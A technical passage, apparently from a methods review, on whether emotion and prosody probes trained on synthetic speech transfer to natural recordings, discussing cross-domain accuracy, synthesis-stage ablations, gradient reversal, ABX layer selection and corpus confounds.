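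Four graduate students from the research group then listened to the generated clips and discarded those in which the target emotion was unclear. They knew the target when they judged each clip, and agreeing that a clip sounds fearful is easier than naming fear unprompted. This filter therefore removes flat performances but doesn't show that a listener who wasn't told the target would have named it.

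### Training in both directions

Ge and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Emotion2vec on recordings from IEMOCAP, RAVDESS (another acted corpus) and TESS, and a second copy on generated counterparts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time on TESS and 25% on IEMOCAP.

| Training speech | Natural TESS | Generated TESS | Natural IEMOCAP | Generated IEMOCAP |
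|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 99.64 | 15.31 | 71.28 | 49.58 |
| Generated | 15.00 | 91.84 | 55.67 | 89.20 |

On TESS, both classifiers fell to roughly chance accuracy when the origin of the speech changed. The classifier trained on generated speech scored only 22.12% on natural RAVDESS.

The generated test sets are small. The reported percentages are consistent with 196 clips for TESS, 17 of them happy, and 361 for IEMOCAP. Sampling error can't explain a fall of 84 points, but the uneven mix of emotions does affect how to interpret the IEMOCAP figures. About 51% of the generated IEMOCAP clips are neutral, so always answering "neutral" would score slightly higher than the classifier trained on recordings. With the four emotions weighted equally, that classifier scores 53% on generated speech, down from 72% on natural speech but still well above the 25% expected by chance.

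The errors also lean in a consistent direction. Classifiers trained on generated speech apparently tend to give natural speech calm labels, while those trained on recordings apparently tend to give generated speech agitated labels. The classifier trained on generated speech recognised every neutral TESS recording but only 2 of the 240 emotional ones. On IEMOCAP it recognised 87% of the sad recordings and 17% of the happy ones. The classifier trained on recordings recognised none of the 37 neutral generated TESS clips, and 29 of its 30 correct answers on generated TESS were for angry or fearful speech. On generated IEMOCAP clips it recognised 80% of the happy ones and 25% of the sad ones.

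A shift like the one in the worked example would produce this pattern, since it moves all clips of one origin the same way. New thresholds might then recover part of the loss, but Ge and colleagues report only accuracy, so we can't tell how much. Such a shift could come from a synthesis fingerprint, or the filtered generated clips could actually be more animated than the recordings.

The training and test clips also differed in more than synthesis. Both TESS speakers were probably in the training data, which would help explain the 99.64%, and the generated clips may have had other voices. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) retested seven published configurations of emotion models on recordings and found their headline accuracies fell by 6.9 to 63.1 points when the test speakers were absent from training. In *SETEAB* (2026), the best of four models averaged only 37.53% when trained on one recorded corpus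 and tested on another. Without a comparable test on recordings of new speakers, we can't attribute the whole 84 points to synthesis.

### Linear probes on the frozen embeddings

Ge and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the embeddings of a frozen Emotion2vec, using clips balanced across emotions and synthesis systems. Accuracy, averaged over classes, was 99.81% for distinguishing natural from generated speech, 96.25% for identifying the vocoder, 75.01% for identifying the synthesis system and 59.86% for recognizing emotion.

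These four numbers are not directly comparable because the tasks have different numbers of classes. Guessing scores 50% on natural versus generated, but only 14.3% on seven emotions. With $K$ equally likely classes, one can rescale an accuracy $a$ so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

$$a' = \frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Natural versus generated then scores 0.996, and emotion scores 0.53 if the probe covered all seven emotions. The system probe would score 0.67 with four systems, so the gap between emotion and system is smaller than it first looks. The paper doesn't state the number of classes for the last three probes, but the order would probably be the same for any plausible numbers.

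Probes also have a lower accuracy ceiling on emotion labels than on whether a clip is synthetic. In *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025), forty listeners identified the intended emotion, one of four, in only 70.8% of real recordings. Whether a clip is synthetic is a matter of fact, and a probe can in principle classify every clip correctly.

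In two-dimensional t-SNE maps, speech from particular synthesis systems formed clusters away from the recordings, and each cluster contained all the emotions. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the displacement comes from the system rather than the emotion. If so, a researcher who generates angry clips with one system and neutral clips with another risks training a probe to distinguish the systems instead of the emotions. Using the same system for both reduces that risk.

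### Which stage of synthesis loses the emotion

Ge and colleagues replaced the input to each of CosyVoice 2's three stages (token prediction, flow matching and the vocoder) with the equivalent from a natural TESS recording to find out which stage lowers emotion accuracy.

They first computed the recording's spectrogram and had the vocoder rebuild the waveform, so that only the vocoder could cause errors. Next they converted the recording into speech tokens and ran the flow-matching network and the vocoder. Finally they kept only the transcript and let the language model predict the tokens. The table shows the results when the original recording also served as the voice reference.

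| Input from the recording | Stages that ran | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The waveform itself | None | 83.93% |
| Spectrogram | Vocoder | 82.43% |
| Speech tokens | Flow matching, vocoder | 84.07% |
| Transcript | Language model, flow matching, vocoder | 34.57% |

The starting figure is 83.93% rather than the earlier 99.64%, so this experiment apparently used a different classifier. The percentages fit a test on all 2,800 TESS clips, which makes this test much larger than the previous one.

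The vocoder lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and the version with true tokens did as well as the original. Almost all the loss came from the language model's token predictions. The researchers repeated the test with half the recording as the reference, with the other TESS speaker, and with a speaker from RAVDESS. Accuracy from text was about 30% overall and fell as the reference became less like the target. Discarding clips with unclear emotion raised the 34.57% accuracy to about 50%, recovering roughly a third of the loss. Token prediction was also the main source of error in IndexTTS 2.

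The vocoder is therefore easy to identify in the embeddings but does little harm to emotion recognition, so vocoder artifacts don't fully explain what goes wrong. Tokens taken from a recording evidently preserve most of the speaker's delivery, including its timing, and the later stages only render it again. When the language model starts from a transcript, it has to generate the delivery itself. *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026) offers some support for this account. Transferring the activity of selected components in such a language model raised the pitch and energy of the resulting speech for anger and lowered both for sadness, in at least 23 of 24 pairs.

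The ablation has limited bearing on the opening example because its classifier learned emotion from recordings and so couldn't have learned to use vocoder traces as a cue. A probe trained on generated speech can learn to use them whenever they vary with the label. Ge and colleagues didn't run the ablation on their classifier trained on generated speech, though it would have been very informative. If that classifier's 15% on natural TESS had risen sharply once the recordings had been through the vocoder, the absence of vocoder traces would explain the low score. If it had stayed near 15%, how the emotions were performed would be the more likely cause.

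### Gradient reversal

Because the embeddings contain so much information about the source, Ge and colleagues used domain-adversarial training to try to prevent the emotion classifier from using it. A small trainable network converts each frozen Emotion2vec embedding into a new vector $h$. One classifier predicts the emotion from $h$, and a second, the adversary, predicts the domain, such as natural or generated. The adversary is trained to predict the domain correctly, while the small network is trained to make those predictions fail.

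The device that sets them against each other is the gradient reversal layer, which comes from *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). It sits between $h$ and the adversary. During prediction it passes $h$ through unchanged. During training, when the error signal travels backwards, it multiplies that signal by $-\lambda$. If $\theta$ stands for the small network's weights and $\eta$ for the step size, each training step is

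$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{emo}}}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The first term reduces the emotion error $L_{\text{emo}}$, and the second increases the domain error $L_{\text{dom}}$. Ideally, $h$ then encodes the emotion but not the source.

The training data combined about 40,000 recordings with about 4,000 generated clips that had passed the filter. CosyVoice 2 and Kimi-Audio generated these clips, using wording from TESS and IEMOCAP. For testing, the researchers generated speech with CREMA-D wording, using the same two systems and four that were not in the training data: IndexTTS 2, GLM-4-Voice and two commercial systems based on GPT-4o. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

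| Classifier | Natural CREMA-D | Generated, familiar systems | Generated, unfamiliar systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reversal | 78.43 | 32.77 | 49.38 |
| Adversary predicts natural or generated | 72.10 | 47.30 | 50.21 |
| Adversary predicts the vocoder | 71.70 | 51.35 | 46.88 |
| Adversary predicts the system | 71.96 | 41.22 | 43.87 |

Three more versions balanced the domains within each training batch. They scored 42.9–46.3% on familiar systems and 45.0–47.5% on unfamiliar ones.

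Ge and colleagues conclude that the method does not improve generalisation. This is right for unfamiliar systems, where only one of the six versions beat the ordinary classifier, by 0.83 points, or about eight clips. But they do not mention in their conclusion that all six beat it on familiar systems, by 8 to 19 points. However, accuracy on natural CREMA-D fell by 5 to 7 points.

This is roughly what one would expect if each system's fingerprint lies partly in its own direction. The adversary can only remove differences that occur in the training data, and a new system introduces others. Even the differences seen in training may not have been removed completely. The researchers take the adversary's rising error as evidence that reversal worked, but the error can also rise because the adversary fails to keep up with changes in $h$ during training, while the information remains. Fitting a fresh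 probe to $h$ would have shown whether it did.

Filtering may have made the task even harder. It left the generated clips with a different mix of emotions from the recordings, so training a network to make the two sets look alike will tend to remove some of the emotional information as well.

A larger model helped more than reversal did. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a speech language model, on mixed natural and generated data without an adversary. The model reached 68.92% on the familiar systems and 57.07% on the unfamiliar ones, compared with 82.24% on natural CREMA-D.

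### Shortcuts or a different performance

Ge and colleagues infer that emotion classifiers exploit shortcuts instead of learning what emotion sounds like. But synthesis systems may also express emotion differently from people, in which case a classifier that has learned what human anger sounds like could still fail to recognize synthetic anger.

The ablation favours this second reading, because the loss came at the stage that generates the vocal performance. Results from human listeners favour it too. Corrêa and colleagues gave three text-to-speech systems emotional recordings to imitate and did not filter the output. Listeners recognised the emotion in 62.0% of clips from F5-TTS, 58.1% from CosyVoice 2 and 39.4% from StyleTTS2, all below the 70.8% for real recordings. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) describes two detectors of generated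 speech that rely on such differences, on the premise that synthesis systems render emotion imperfectly.

Still, a different performance can't fully explain the result. C2SER, another emotion recogniser, classified 54.59% of the generated TESS clips correctly, compared with 15.31% for the fine-tuned Emotion2vec, so the clips did contain usable evidence of emotion. C2SER scored 47.50% on natural TESS. Ge and colleagues present C2SER and Gemini 2.5 Pro as further examples of the gap between natural and generated speech, but both did slightly better on the generated TESS clips than on the natural ones, and Gemini also did slightly better on generated IEMOCAP clips. The filter favours generated speech in this comparison. Even so, the sharp drop in accuracy on TESS looks more like a fault of one fine-tuned classifier, which had learned two speakers very well, than a general property of generated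 speech.

Classifier accuracy also doesn't closely track listeners' judgments across systems. Ge and colleagues found no strong relation between the share of a system's clips that annotators judged expressive and Emotion2vec's accuracy on that system. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, a classifier trained on recordings scored between 46% and 53% on all three systems, although listeners' scores differed by more than 20 points. This suggests that the classifier and the listeners used different cues. Along with the gains from gradient reversal on familiar systems, it is probably the best argument for shortcuts here. The balance between shortcuts and performance may also differ between systems. For CosyVoice 2 and IndexTTS 2, the ablation is direct evidence that the performance matters, but the study includes no such test of the two speech language models or the two commercial systems.

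Speech language models that answer in words have a more easily identified shortcut, the meaning of the spoken words. Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio averaged 73.3% on two datasets in which the words usually reveal the emotion, and 19.6% on TESS and CREMA-D, where they don't. Telling the models to ignore the words made no difference. When Corrêa and colleagues tested four other models on speech whose words and tone of voice conveyed different emotions, the models' answers were strongly associated with the emotion of the words (Cramér's V of 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1) and barely with that of the voice (0.08).

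### Dependence on Emotion2vec

Nearly all the detailed results, including the probes, the ablation and the adversarial training, rely on Emotion2vec, which may be an unusual encoder. In *The False Resonance*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared sets of three clips by one speaker. They measured how often the embedding of a reference clip was closer to a clip with the same emotion than to one with the same words. Chance is 50%. On CREMA-D, the base version of Emotion2vec scored 3.38%, against 50.62% for wav2vec 2.0 and 58.84% for TERA, another self-supervised encoder. As they point out, a trained classifier can learn to ignore the wording, unlike a raw distance, so the low score doesn't invalidate the emotion accuracies. But it does make it risky to assume that other encoders would mix emotion and synthesis in the same proportions.

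Results also vary with the synthesis system. Emotion2vec scored 46.42% and 64.16% on the two commercial systems with TESS wording. In *EME-TTS* (2025), a larger version of the encoder labelled 73% of 1,550 generated clips correctly, compared with 67% for listeners in a separate test. Nobody seems to have published a replication of, or reply to, the study by Ge and colleagues, which first appeared in March 2026.

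## Testing a probe on natural speech

The researcher who derived an "anger" vector from generated speech can test it in six steps, using recordings of angry and neutral people.

1. Choose a layer, fit the direction on generated speech, and freeze the direction, the threshold and any rescaling of the activations.
2. Run natural recordings with the same two labels through the speech model and score them along the frozen direction.
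3. Compute the accuracy at the old threshold and the AUC, separately for each corpus.
4. Train a second probe on natural speech at the same layer and test it on new speakers from the same corpus. Its AUC is the ceiling.
5. Apply the second probe to generated speech. This is the reverse test.
6. Repeat the comparison at every layer, and check whether accuracy rises and falls at the same layers for generated and natural speech.

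The rescaling in step 1 is easy to get wrong. Many probes first subtract the mean activation of the training clips. If the researcher subtracts the mean of the natural test clips instead, she shifts the threshold to fit those clips, and the accuracy she measures is no longer that of the original probe.

Step 3 requires both numbers to distinguish a shifted threshold from a tilted direction, and enough clips to estimate them precisely. With 100 angry and 100 neutral clips, an AUC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about ±0.07, and the uncertainty is larger if all the clips come from a few speakers.

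The first probe's AUC should be judged against the ceiling set by the second probe. An AUC of 0.75 is poor if the second probe reaches 0.95 and good if it reaches 0.78. Both probes should have about the same number of training clips, and the second probe must be tested on material that was not in its training set. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when a speech language model would make up an answer. When questions about the same passage appeared in both the training and test sets, the AUROC was near 1.0 in cases where a split by passage gave roughly chance. A ceiling inflated by such overlap would make any probe trained on generated speech look bad.

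### A forward test without a ceiling

In *WHISTRESS*, Yosha, Shteyman and Adi (2025) ran the forward test for a different property, the stress a speaker puts on particular words. They trained a small network on the activations of a frozen Whisper model. The network has about seven million parameters and is more flexible than a linear probe. All 15,000 training clips came from Google's text-to-speech service, which they set to make the stressed words louder, slower and 1.5 semitones higher, with some random variation.

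The network's F1 score was 0.909 on held-out clips from the same service and 0.689 on natural recordings from Expresso. The generated training speech may not explain the whole difference, because Expresso may be a hard test set. EmphaClass, an existing model whose training data closely resembled Expresso, scored only 0.654 on it. Yosha and colleagues write that they could not train a ceiling model because not enough natural speech with stress labels is available.

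Precision and recall are more informative here than the F1 score. On Expresso, the network found 86% of the stressed words, but only 57% of the words it marked as stressed were. It also marked too many words in EmphAssess, a set of generated speech from another source, where its recall was 98% and its precision 67%. A badly placed threshold would produce this pattern, and so would differences between corpora in how much emphasis counts as stress. The AUC would have helped show how much of the loss a new threshold could recover.

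*Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (2026) trains the two model designs on MMEE, a dataset whose emphasis labels come from human perception, and tests them on the generated collections. It also tests the original models on MMEE, and reports strong transfer in both directions. EmphaClass transferred much better from MMEE to EmphAssess than the reverse. The other design transferred slightly better from generated speech to MMEE, probably because the original version used an English-only Whisper and the retrained version used a different one. A difference between the two directions is hard to interpret unless both tests use the same encoder.

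The table lists what the main combinations of results would tell the researcher with the anger vector.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AUC near the ceiling, old threshold works | The direction tracks something that natural speech shares | Whether that is anger or something that accompanies it, such as loudness |
| AUC near the ceiling, old threshold fails | The scores shift but the ranking survives | Whether synthesis or the recording conditions cause the shift |
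| AUC well below the ceiling | The direction relies partly on something the recordings lack | Whether that is a fingerprint or the system's way of performing anger |
| AUC and ceiling both near chance | Nothing about the direction | Whether the labels are poor or the layer doesn't encode anger |
| Forward test fails, reverse test succeeds | Generated clips contain human cues to anger, but the first probe relied on others | What the other cues are |
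| Forward test succeeds, reverse test fails | The second probe relies on cues that the generated clips lack | Whether those cues belong to anger or to the corpus |

A disappointing probe will usually fall in the third row, where natural recordings alone can't separate the two explanations.

### Prosodic ABX: the same words recorded and generated

Step 6 matters because researchers often choose a layer by its results on generated speech. Yosha and colleagues chose Whisper's ninth layer (F1 score 0.909) over its twelfth (0.884). They did not check whether the ninth layer was also better on recordings.

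In *Prosodic ABX*, Sun and colleagues measured the loss from such a choice. In an ABX test, a listener or a model decides whether clip X is more like clip A or B. Here, one speaker says A and B with the same speech sounds but different prosody. In English, A might be the noun *subject*, stressed on the first syllable, and B the verb, stressed on the second. X would then be a different speaker saying the noun.

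Each clip produces a sequence of activation vectors at a given layer. Dynamic time warping stretches two sequences so that they line up as closely as possible. The distance between them is the total remaining difference divided by the length of the alignment. A set of three clips, A, B and X, scores 1 if X is closer to A, 0 if X is closer to B, and 0.5 if the distances are equal.

Sun and colleagues averaged the scores over speakers, then over word pairs, and subtracted the result from 1 to get an error rate, where chance is 50%. This method keeps the order of events, which matters for a melody, unlike a probe on time-averaged activations.

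They used 15 English pairs that differ in stress and 23 Japanese pairs that differ in pitch accent, each recorded by ten speakers. They used an existing corpus of six actors for 2,310 Mandarin pairs that differ in tone. They generated every pair with four Google voices per language, and generated the English pairs again with four voices from Kokoro, an open neural system. They tested every layer of 17 self-supervised models, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM.

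The models represent these contrasts fairly well in natural speech. On English stress, even the worst model had a lower error rate at its best layer (26%) than native listeners did (29%). Listeners did better on Japanese pitch accent (9% against 19% for the best model) and Mandarin tone (2% against 5%).

To compare generated with natural speech, Sun and colleagues correlated each model's error rates across its layers. They also computed the *regret*, which is the extra error on natural speech from choosing the layer on generated speech:

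$$\text{regret} = e_{\text{nat}}(\hat\ell_{\text{gen}}) - \min_\ell e_{\text{nat}}(\ell), \qquad \hat\ell_{\text{gen}} = \arg\min_\ell e_{\text{gen}}(\ell)$$

Here $e(\ell)$ is the error rate at layer $\ell$. Finally, they ranked the 17 models by their best layer on each kind of speech and correlated the two rankings. The first two columns of numbers are medians over the models.

| Contrast and synthesis system | Layer-profile correlation | Regret, percentage points | Model-ranking correlation (95% interval) |
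|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese pitch accent, Google | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.81 (0.53 to 0.93) |
| Mandarin tone, Google | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.52 (0.10 to 0.89) |
| English stress, Google | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.35 (−0.15 to 0.79) |
| English stress, Kokoro | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.61 (0.25 to 0.82) |

A researcher who chose a layer using generated speech would lose almost nothing for Japanese and Mandarin. For English, the regret of 0.76 points is large relative to the spread between models, since the middle half of them fall within 1.7 points of each other on natural speech. That narrow spread also makes the English ranking hard to reproduce with any substitute for natural speech.

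The two English rows use the same words and models, yet the median layer-profile correlation is 0.50 with one synthesis system and 0.85 with the other. How well generated speech substitutes for natural speech therefore seems to depend on the system as well as the language. The ranking correlations don't show which system is better, because their intervals overlap widely. Sun and colleagues note that the cues to English stress are complex. Speakers can mark stress with pitch, length, loudness or vowel quality, so synthesized speech can differ from natural speech in several ways.

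Probe results on generated and natural speech can also differ greatly when their layer profiles are highly correlated. The correlation doesn't depend on overall level or scale, so it would be 1 even if the probes at every layer made half as many errors on generated speech as on natural speech. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the profiles tend to be smooth and can correlate strongly without agreeing in detail.

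More importantly for the anger vector, ABX doesn't fit a probe, so it has no learned direction that could fail on recordings. It tests whether generated stimuli can replace natural ones when choosing a layer or a model. Generated Japanese could identify the right layer, but a pitch-accent direction fitted there could still contain many synthesis traces.

ABX is also fairly insensitive to a constant fingerprint. When A, B and X all come from one system, the traces they share should have little effect on whether X is closer to A or B. But traces that change with the stress pattern would make A and X more alike and lower the error rate on generated speech. A test set in which A and B are generated and X is recorded would come closer to the forward test.

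### Replacing generated speech with recordings

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tests audio language models as judges of voice assistants. The judge hears a sentence spoken with one of two emotions and picks the reply that suits it. Two extra questions ask the judge to name the emotion it hears, and to pick the suitable reply when the emotion is given in text. The three answers can be right or wrong in eight combinations, and a model's *diagnostic profile* is the share of items in each. The researchers call the extra questions "probes", but they don't train a classifier on the activations.

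Miller and colleagues generated the spoken sentences with an OpenAI text-to-speech system and then replaced them with human recordings of the same sentences. The profiles for generated and natural speech had a Spearman correlation above 0.9 for every model. They conclude that their results are not artifacts of synthetic speech.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question that supplies the emotion in text doesn't depend on the user's voice. Suppose that a judge answers that question correctly 90% of the time and picks the right reply 55% of the time, and that the three outcomes are independent. Its accuracy at hearing the emotion could then fall from 70% to 56% without lowering the Spearman correlation below 1. That fall would reduce the slope between the two sets of proportions to about 0.8, but Miller and colleagues report slopes close to 1, so the actual change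 was probably smaller.

Many of the judges also picked the right reply only about half the time. A judge that ignores tone of voice will have the same profile for any speaker, human or not. In the recordings, the actors often failed to make the emotion clear, so Miller and colleagues generated the speech instead.

In *Steering Intonational Tunes in Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Vigneaux and Cole (2026) in effect ran a reverse test for intonation. In their natural recordings, American English speakers imitate melodies such as the fall of a statement and the rise of a question. A probe on HuBERT's activations distinguished rising from falling endings in held-out human speech with 97.2% accuracy. A second probe distinguished high from low pitch accents, the melody on the stressed syllable, with 92.3% accuracy. Both probes learn which moments of the final word to weight, so they are not simple linear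 probes on averaged activations.

The researchers then had two text-to-speech systems, CSM and Fish Audio S2, speak sentences ending in a full stop or a question mark. The probe for endings recovered the punctuation for 87% of CSM's 180 clips and 92% of S2's. A simple rule based on how much the pitch rises over the final word scored almost the same, 88% and 93%. The probe's errors therefore probably come mostly from clips in which the system's melody didn't match the punctuation, rather than from imperfect transfer.

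The accent probe scored at chance on the generated speech. Vigneaux and Cole argue that the probe may not be faulty, because the generated statements and questions hardly differ where the accent falls. Their average pitch differed by less than 0.1 units on a perceptual scale at the start of the final word, compared with about 2 units at the end. With so little difference to detect, the score is no evidence that the probe works either. Before concluding from a low score that a probe is faulty, a researcher should check by measurement or with listeners that the test speech contains the contrast.

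Vigneaux and Cole also compared directions, which would take little work to add to the six steps. Inside each synthesis system's own language model, they computed one question-minus-statement direction from generated speech and another from the recordings. The cosine between the two was 0.66 in CSM and 0.44 in S2. They then shuffled the labels of the recordings 200 times, and 95% of the resulting cosines had absolute values of at most 0.31 in CSM and 0.19 in S2. This control is necessary because even unrelated directions from the same recordings can have a nonzero cosine with the generated one. In CSM, the shuffled directions had an average cosine of 0.18.

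Part of the cosines' shortfall from 1 comes from a difference in pitch accent rather than from synthesis fingerprints. The human statements and questions differed in accent as well as in their endings, while the generated ones differed almost only in their endings. When Vigneaux and Cole computed the natural direction from endings alone, the cosines rose to 0.78 and 0.80.

The study by Nesterenko and colleagues shows that findings about one model may not hold for another. They used 26 passages, each in a generated version and a version read aloud by people, trimmed every version to 30 seconds, and asked the same 214 questions about each. For 126 of the questions, the passage contained no answer. They instructed two systems to indicate when an answer was missing and counted how often each made one up anyway.

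| System | Made-up answers, generated speech | Made-up answers, human readings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Whisper transcript given to a text model | 11.1% | 65.9% |

The change for Qwen2-Audio could be chance ($p = 0.10$), but the other system went from usually admitting ignorance to usually inventing an answer. Its text model receives the audio only as a transcript, so the transcripts must be responsible. Nesterenko and colleagues point to recognition errors, such as "Ontario" for "Monterey". They don't test why a faulty transcript would make the text model answer more often instead of less.

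The same researchers had earlier concluded, from an experiment with only generated speech, that the transcript-based system could tell when to abstain, but the results on human readings overturned that conclusion. Evidence that generated speech can fairly replace human speech when testing one model is thus weak evidence that it can for another. However, the comparison used a single text-to-speech system, and the voices changed along with the naturalness. It also compared the models' answers rather than probe directions. The researchers evaluated their probe for made-up answers on human readings, with an AUROC of 0.773, but didn't test whether it transfers between generated and human speech.

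### Confounds in natural corpora

Natural corpora have shortcuts too, so a low score on one of them may be due to the corpus rather than the probe. For example, some corpora label the emotion that an actor intended and others the emotion that listeners heard. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) studies this difference in Emozionalmente, which has 6,902 acted clips with both kinds of label and five listener judgments per clip. It uses only one corpus because differences in speakers and acoustics between corpora would obscure the effect of the labels.

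When a small number of people express every emotion in a corpus, a probe trained on it can learn how those individuals sound when angry. *Beyond Accuracy* singles out RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE as corpora of this kind, and SAVEE has only four speakers. *AudioFM* guards against this problem in RAVDESS by keeping four of the 24 actors for testing. For TESS, it holds out words instead, so both speakers appear in the training and test data.

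Differences in rooms and microphones can let a classifier predict the label from silence alone. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports a classifier that identified Alzheimer's disease with 87.6% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other clinical collections. In one of them, a classifier using wav2vec 2.0 features of the silences identified the recording site with an F1 score of 0.89.

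Their evidence is more mixed for diagnoses. With the same features, silence gave the same score as full recordings for depression (0.74) and a slightly higher one for dysarthria, a disorder of speech control (0.90 against 0.87). But the dysarthria collection has 15 speakers, so the test set contained about three people. In the two Parkinson's collections, full recordings did clearly better than silence, with F1 scores of 0.75 against 0.65 and 0.74 against 0.46.

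A probe trained on natural speech can learn the room or the speakers, which raises the ceiling and makes the anger vector look worse by comparison. The probe may also fail the reverse test, because the generated clips lack that room. The forward test is less vulnerable to these confounds because it uses a direction learned from generated speech, which doesn't include the corpus's rooms. Those rooms can raise the direction's score only by coincidence, for example if the angry actors stood closer to the microphone and the direction responds to loudness.

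A probe may do well on a natural corpus because of that corpus's own confounds, and the best way to address this objection is to test on several corpora whose confounds differ. If the anger vector ranks clips well in a studio corpus, a crowd-sourced corpus and a set of telephone calls, with different speakers and labelling methods, confounds are unlikely to explain all three results. The corpora should include spontaneous speech, because acted corpora may all share the same exaggerated style, and a vector that represents only theatrical anger could rank clips well in all of them.

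The researcher should compute the AUC within each corpus and not pool the clips. Take two corpora of equal size, one with 70% angry clips and the other with 30%. Scoring each clip only by the corpus it comes from gives

$$\text{AUC} = 0.7 \times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.70$$

without any use of the voice. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) finds nearly this value, 0.697, for five real depression corpora. Classifiers trained and tested on all five together had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.73, depending on the features. When the test corpus was absent from training, the AUCs dropped to between 0.43 and 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

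Every recording in those tests was natural, so a failure to transfer doesn't by itself show that synthesis is the cause. The ceiling probe from step 4 is a demanding standard because it is trained and tested on the same corpus. A fairer reference is a probe trained on one natural corpus and tested on another. Suppose the anger vector has an AUC of 0.75 on CREMA-D, where the ceiling is 0.95, and a probe trained on RAVDESS recordings reaches 0.77 there. Most of the 20-point gap would then come from changing corpora, and little from using generated training speech.

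## Mixing synthesis systems and matching the stimuli

The researcher can build the training set so that the anger vector depends less on synthesis traces and on one system's way of performing anger. She can use several synthesis systems so that their peculiarities partly average out, and match the clips so that both classes carry the same traces.

### The crossed design

In a *crossed design*, every system renders every class in equal numbers. The researcher in the opening example could have four systems speak fifty sentences each, once angrily and once neutrally, which gives the same four hundred clips as before. Write the activations of a clip from system $k$ as

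$$h = m + f_k + y\,(u + r_k) + n$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ for angry clips and $-1$ for neutral ones, $m$ is the overall average and $n$ is noise. The vector $f_k$ is the part of the system's fingerprint that is the same in both classes, and $u$ is the representation of anger that all the systems share. The vector $r_k$ contains everything else that changes with anger in system $k$, including both synthesis traces and habits of performance. Because each system contributes equally to both classes, $f_k$ cancels when she subtracts the class means:

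$$v = 2\Big(u + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\Big)$$

This balance is easy to lose. Ge and colleagues discarded generated clips whose emotion was unclear, and such a filter removes more angry clips from some systems than from others. Suppose system A has 70% of the remaining angry clips and B has 30%, while each has half of the neutral ones. The subtraction then leaves $0.2\,(f_A - f_B)$. With the numbers from the earlier worked example, where the fingerprints are six units apart and the anger classes are two units apart, this adds 1.2 units of fingerprint to two units of anger. The researcher can avoid the problem by subtracting within each system and then averaging the results with equal weight. For a logistic regression, she can weight the clips so that every combination of system and class has the same total weight.

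In *Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) had the synthesis system Kokoro read each of 1,151 questions in four male and four female voices, producing 9,208 clips. Because every voice reads the same questions, the wording can't predict the voice's gender. But a probe for gender could still learn how Kokoro renders male and female voices, since Kokoro made all the clips.

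### How much averaging can remove

Suppose that $u$ and every $r_k$ have length 1, that each $r_k$ is perpendicular to $u$, and that any two of the $r_k$ have a cosine of $\rho$. The squared length of their average, and the cosine of the averaged direction with the concept, are

$$|\bar r|^2 = \frac{K + K(K-1)\rho}{K^2} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}, \qquad \cos(v, u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + |\bar r|^2}}$$

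| Number of systems | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

When the systems' peculiarities are unrelated, mixing four systems already removes most of the error. With $\rho = 0.5$, even sixteen systems reach only 0.81, because the peculiarities they share do not average out. They may share many, since developers reuse vocoders and training corpora, and several systems may have learned to produce angry speech from the same acted recordings.

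The researcher can't tell from generated speech alone which column applies to her. In this model, the directions from two separate systems have a cosine of $(1+\rho)/2$, so $\rho = 0.5$ gives 0.75. But she would also see 0.75 if the $r_k$ were unrelated and each had a length of 0.58 instead of 1. Sixteen systems would then reach a cosine of 0.99 with the concept, compared with 0.81 when $\rho = 0.5$. Close agreement between systems is encouraging, but it doesn't replace a test on natural speech.

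### Holding out a system

In a *leave-one-system-out test*, the researcher fits the direction on all the systems but one, computes the AUC on the remaining system's clips, and repeats this for each system. She should compare each AUC with that of a probe trained on some of the held-out system's sentences and tested on others, because emotion is clearer in some systems' speech than in others'. The ordinary classifier that Ge and colleagues trained did better on unfamiliar systems than on familiar ones. Without each system's own AUC as a ceiling, the researcher can learn little about transfer from such results.

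Holding out a new voice from the same system is a weaker test, because the new voice usually comes through the same vocoder and the same model determines how anger sounds. Yan and colleagues found that fingerprints also survive a change of speaker, so a probe that relies on one can still pass the test. In their study of refusals, Foo and Lee found that their main contrast held for three more synthetic voices, but they did not test human recordings.

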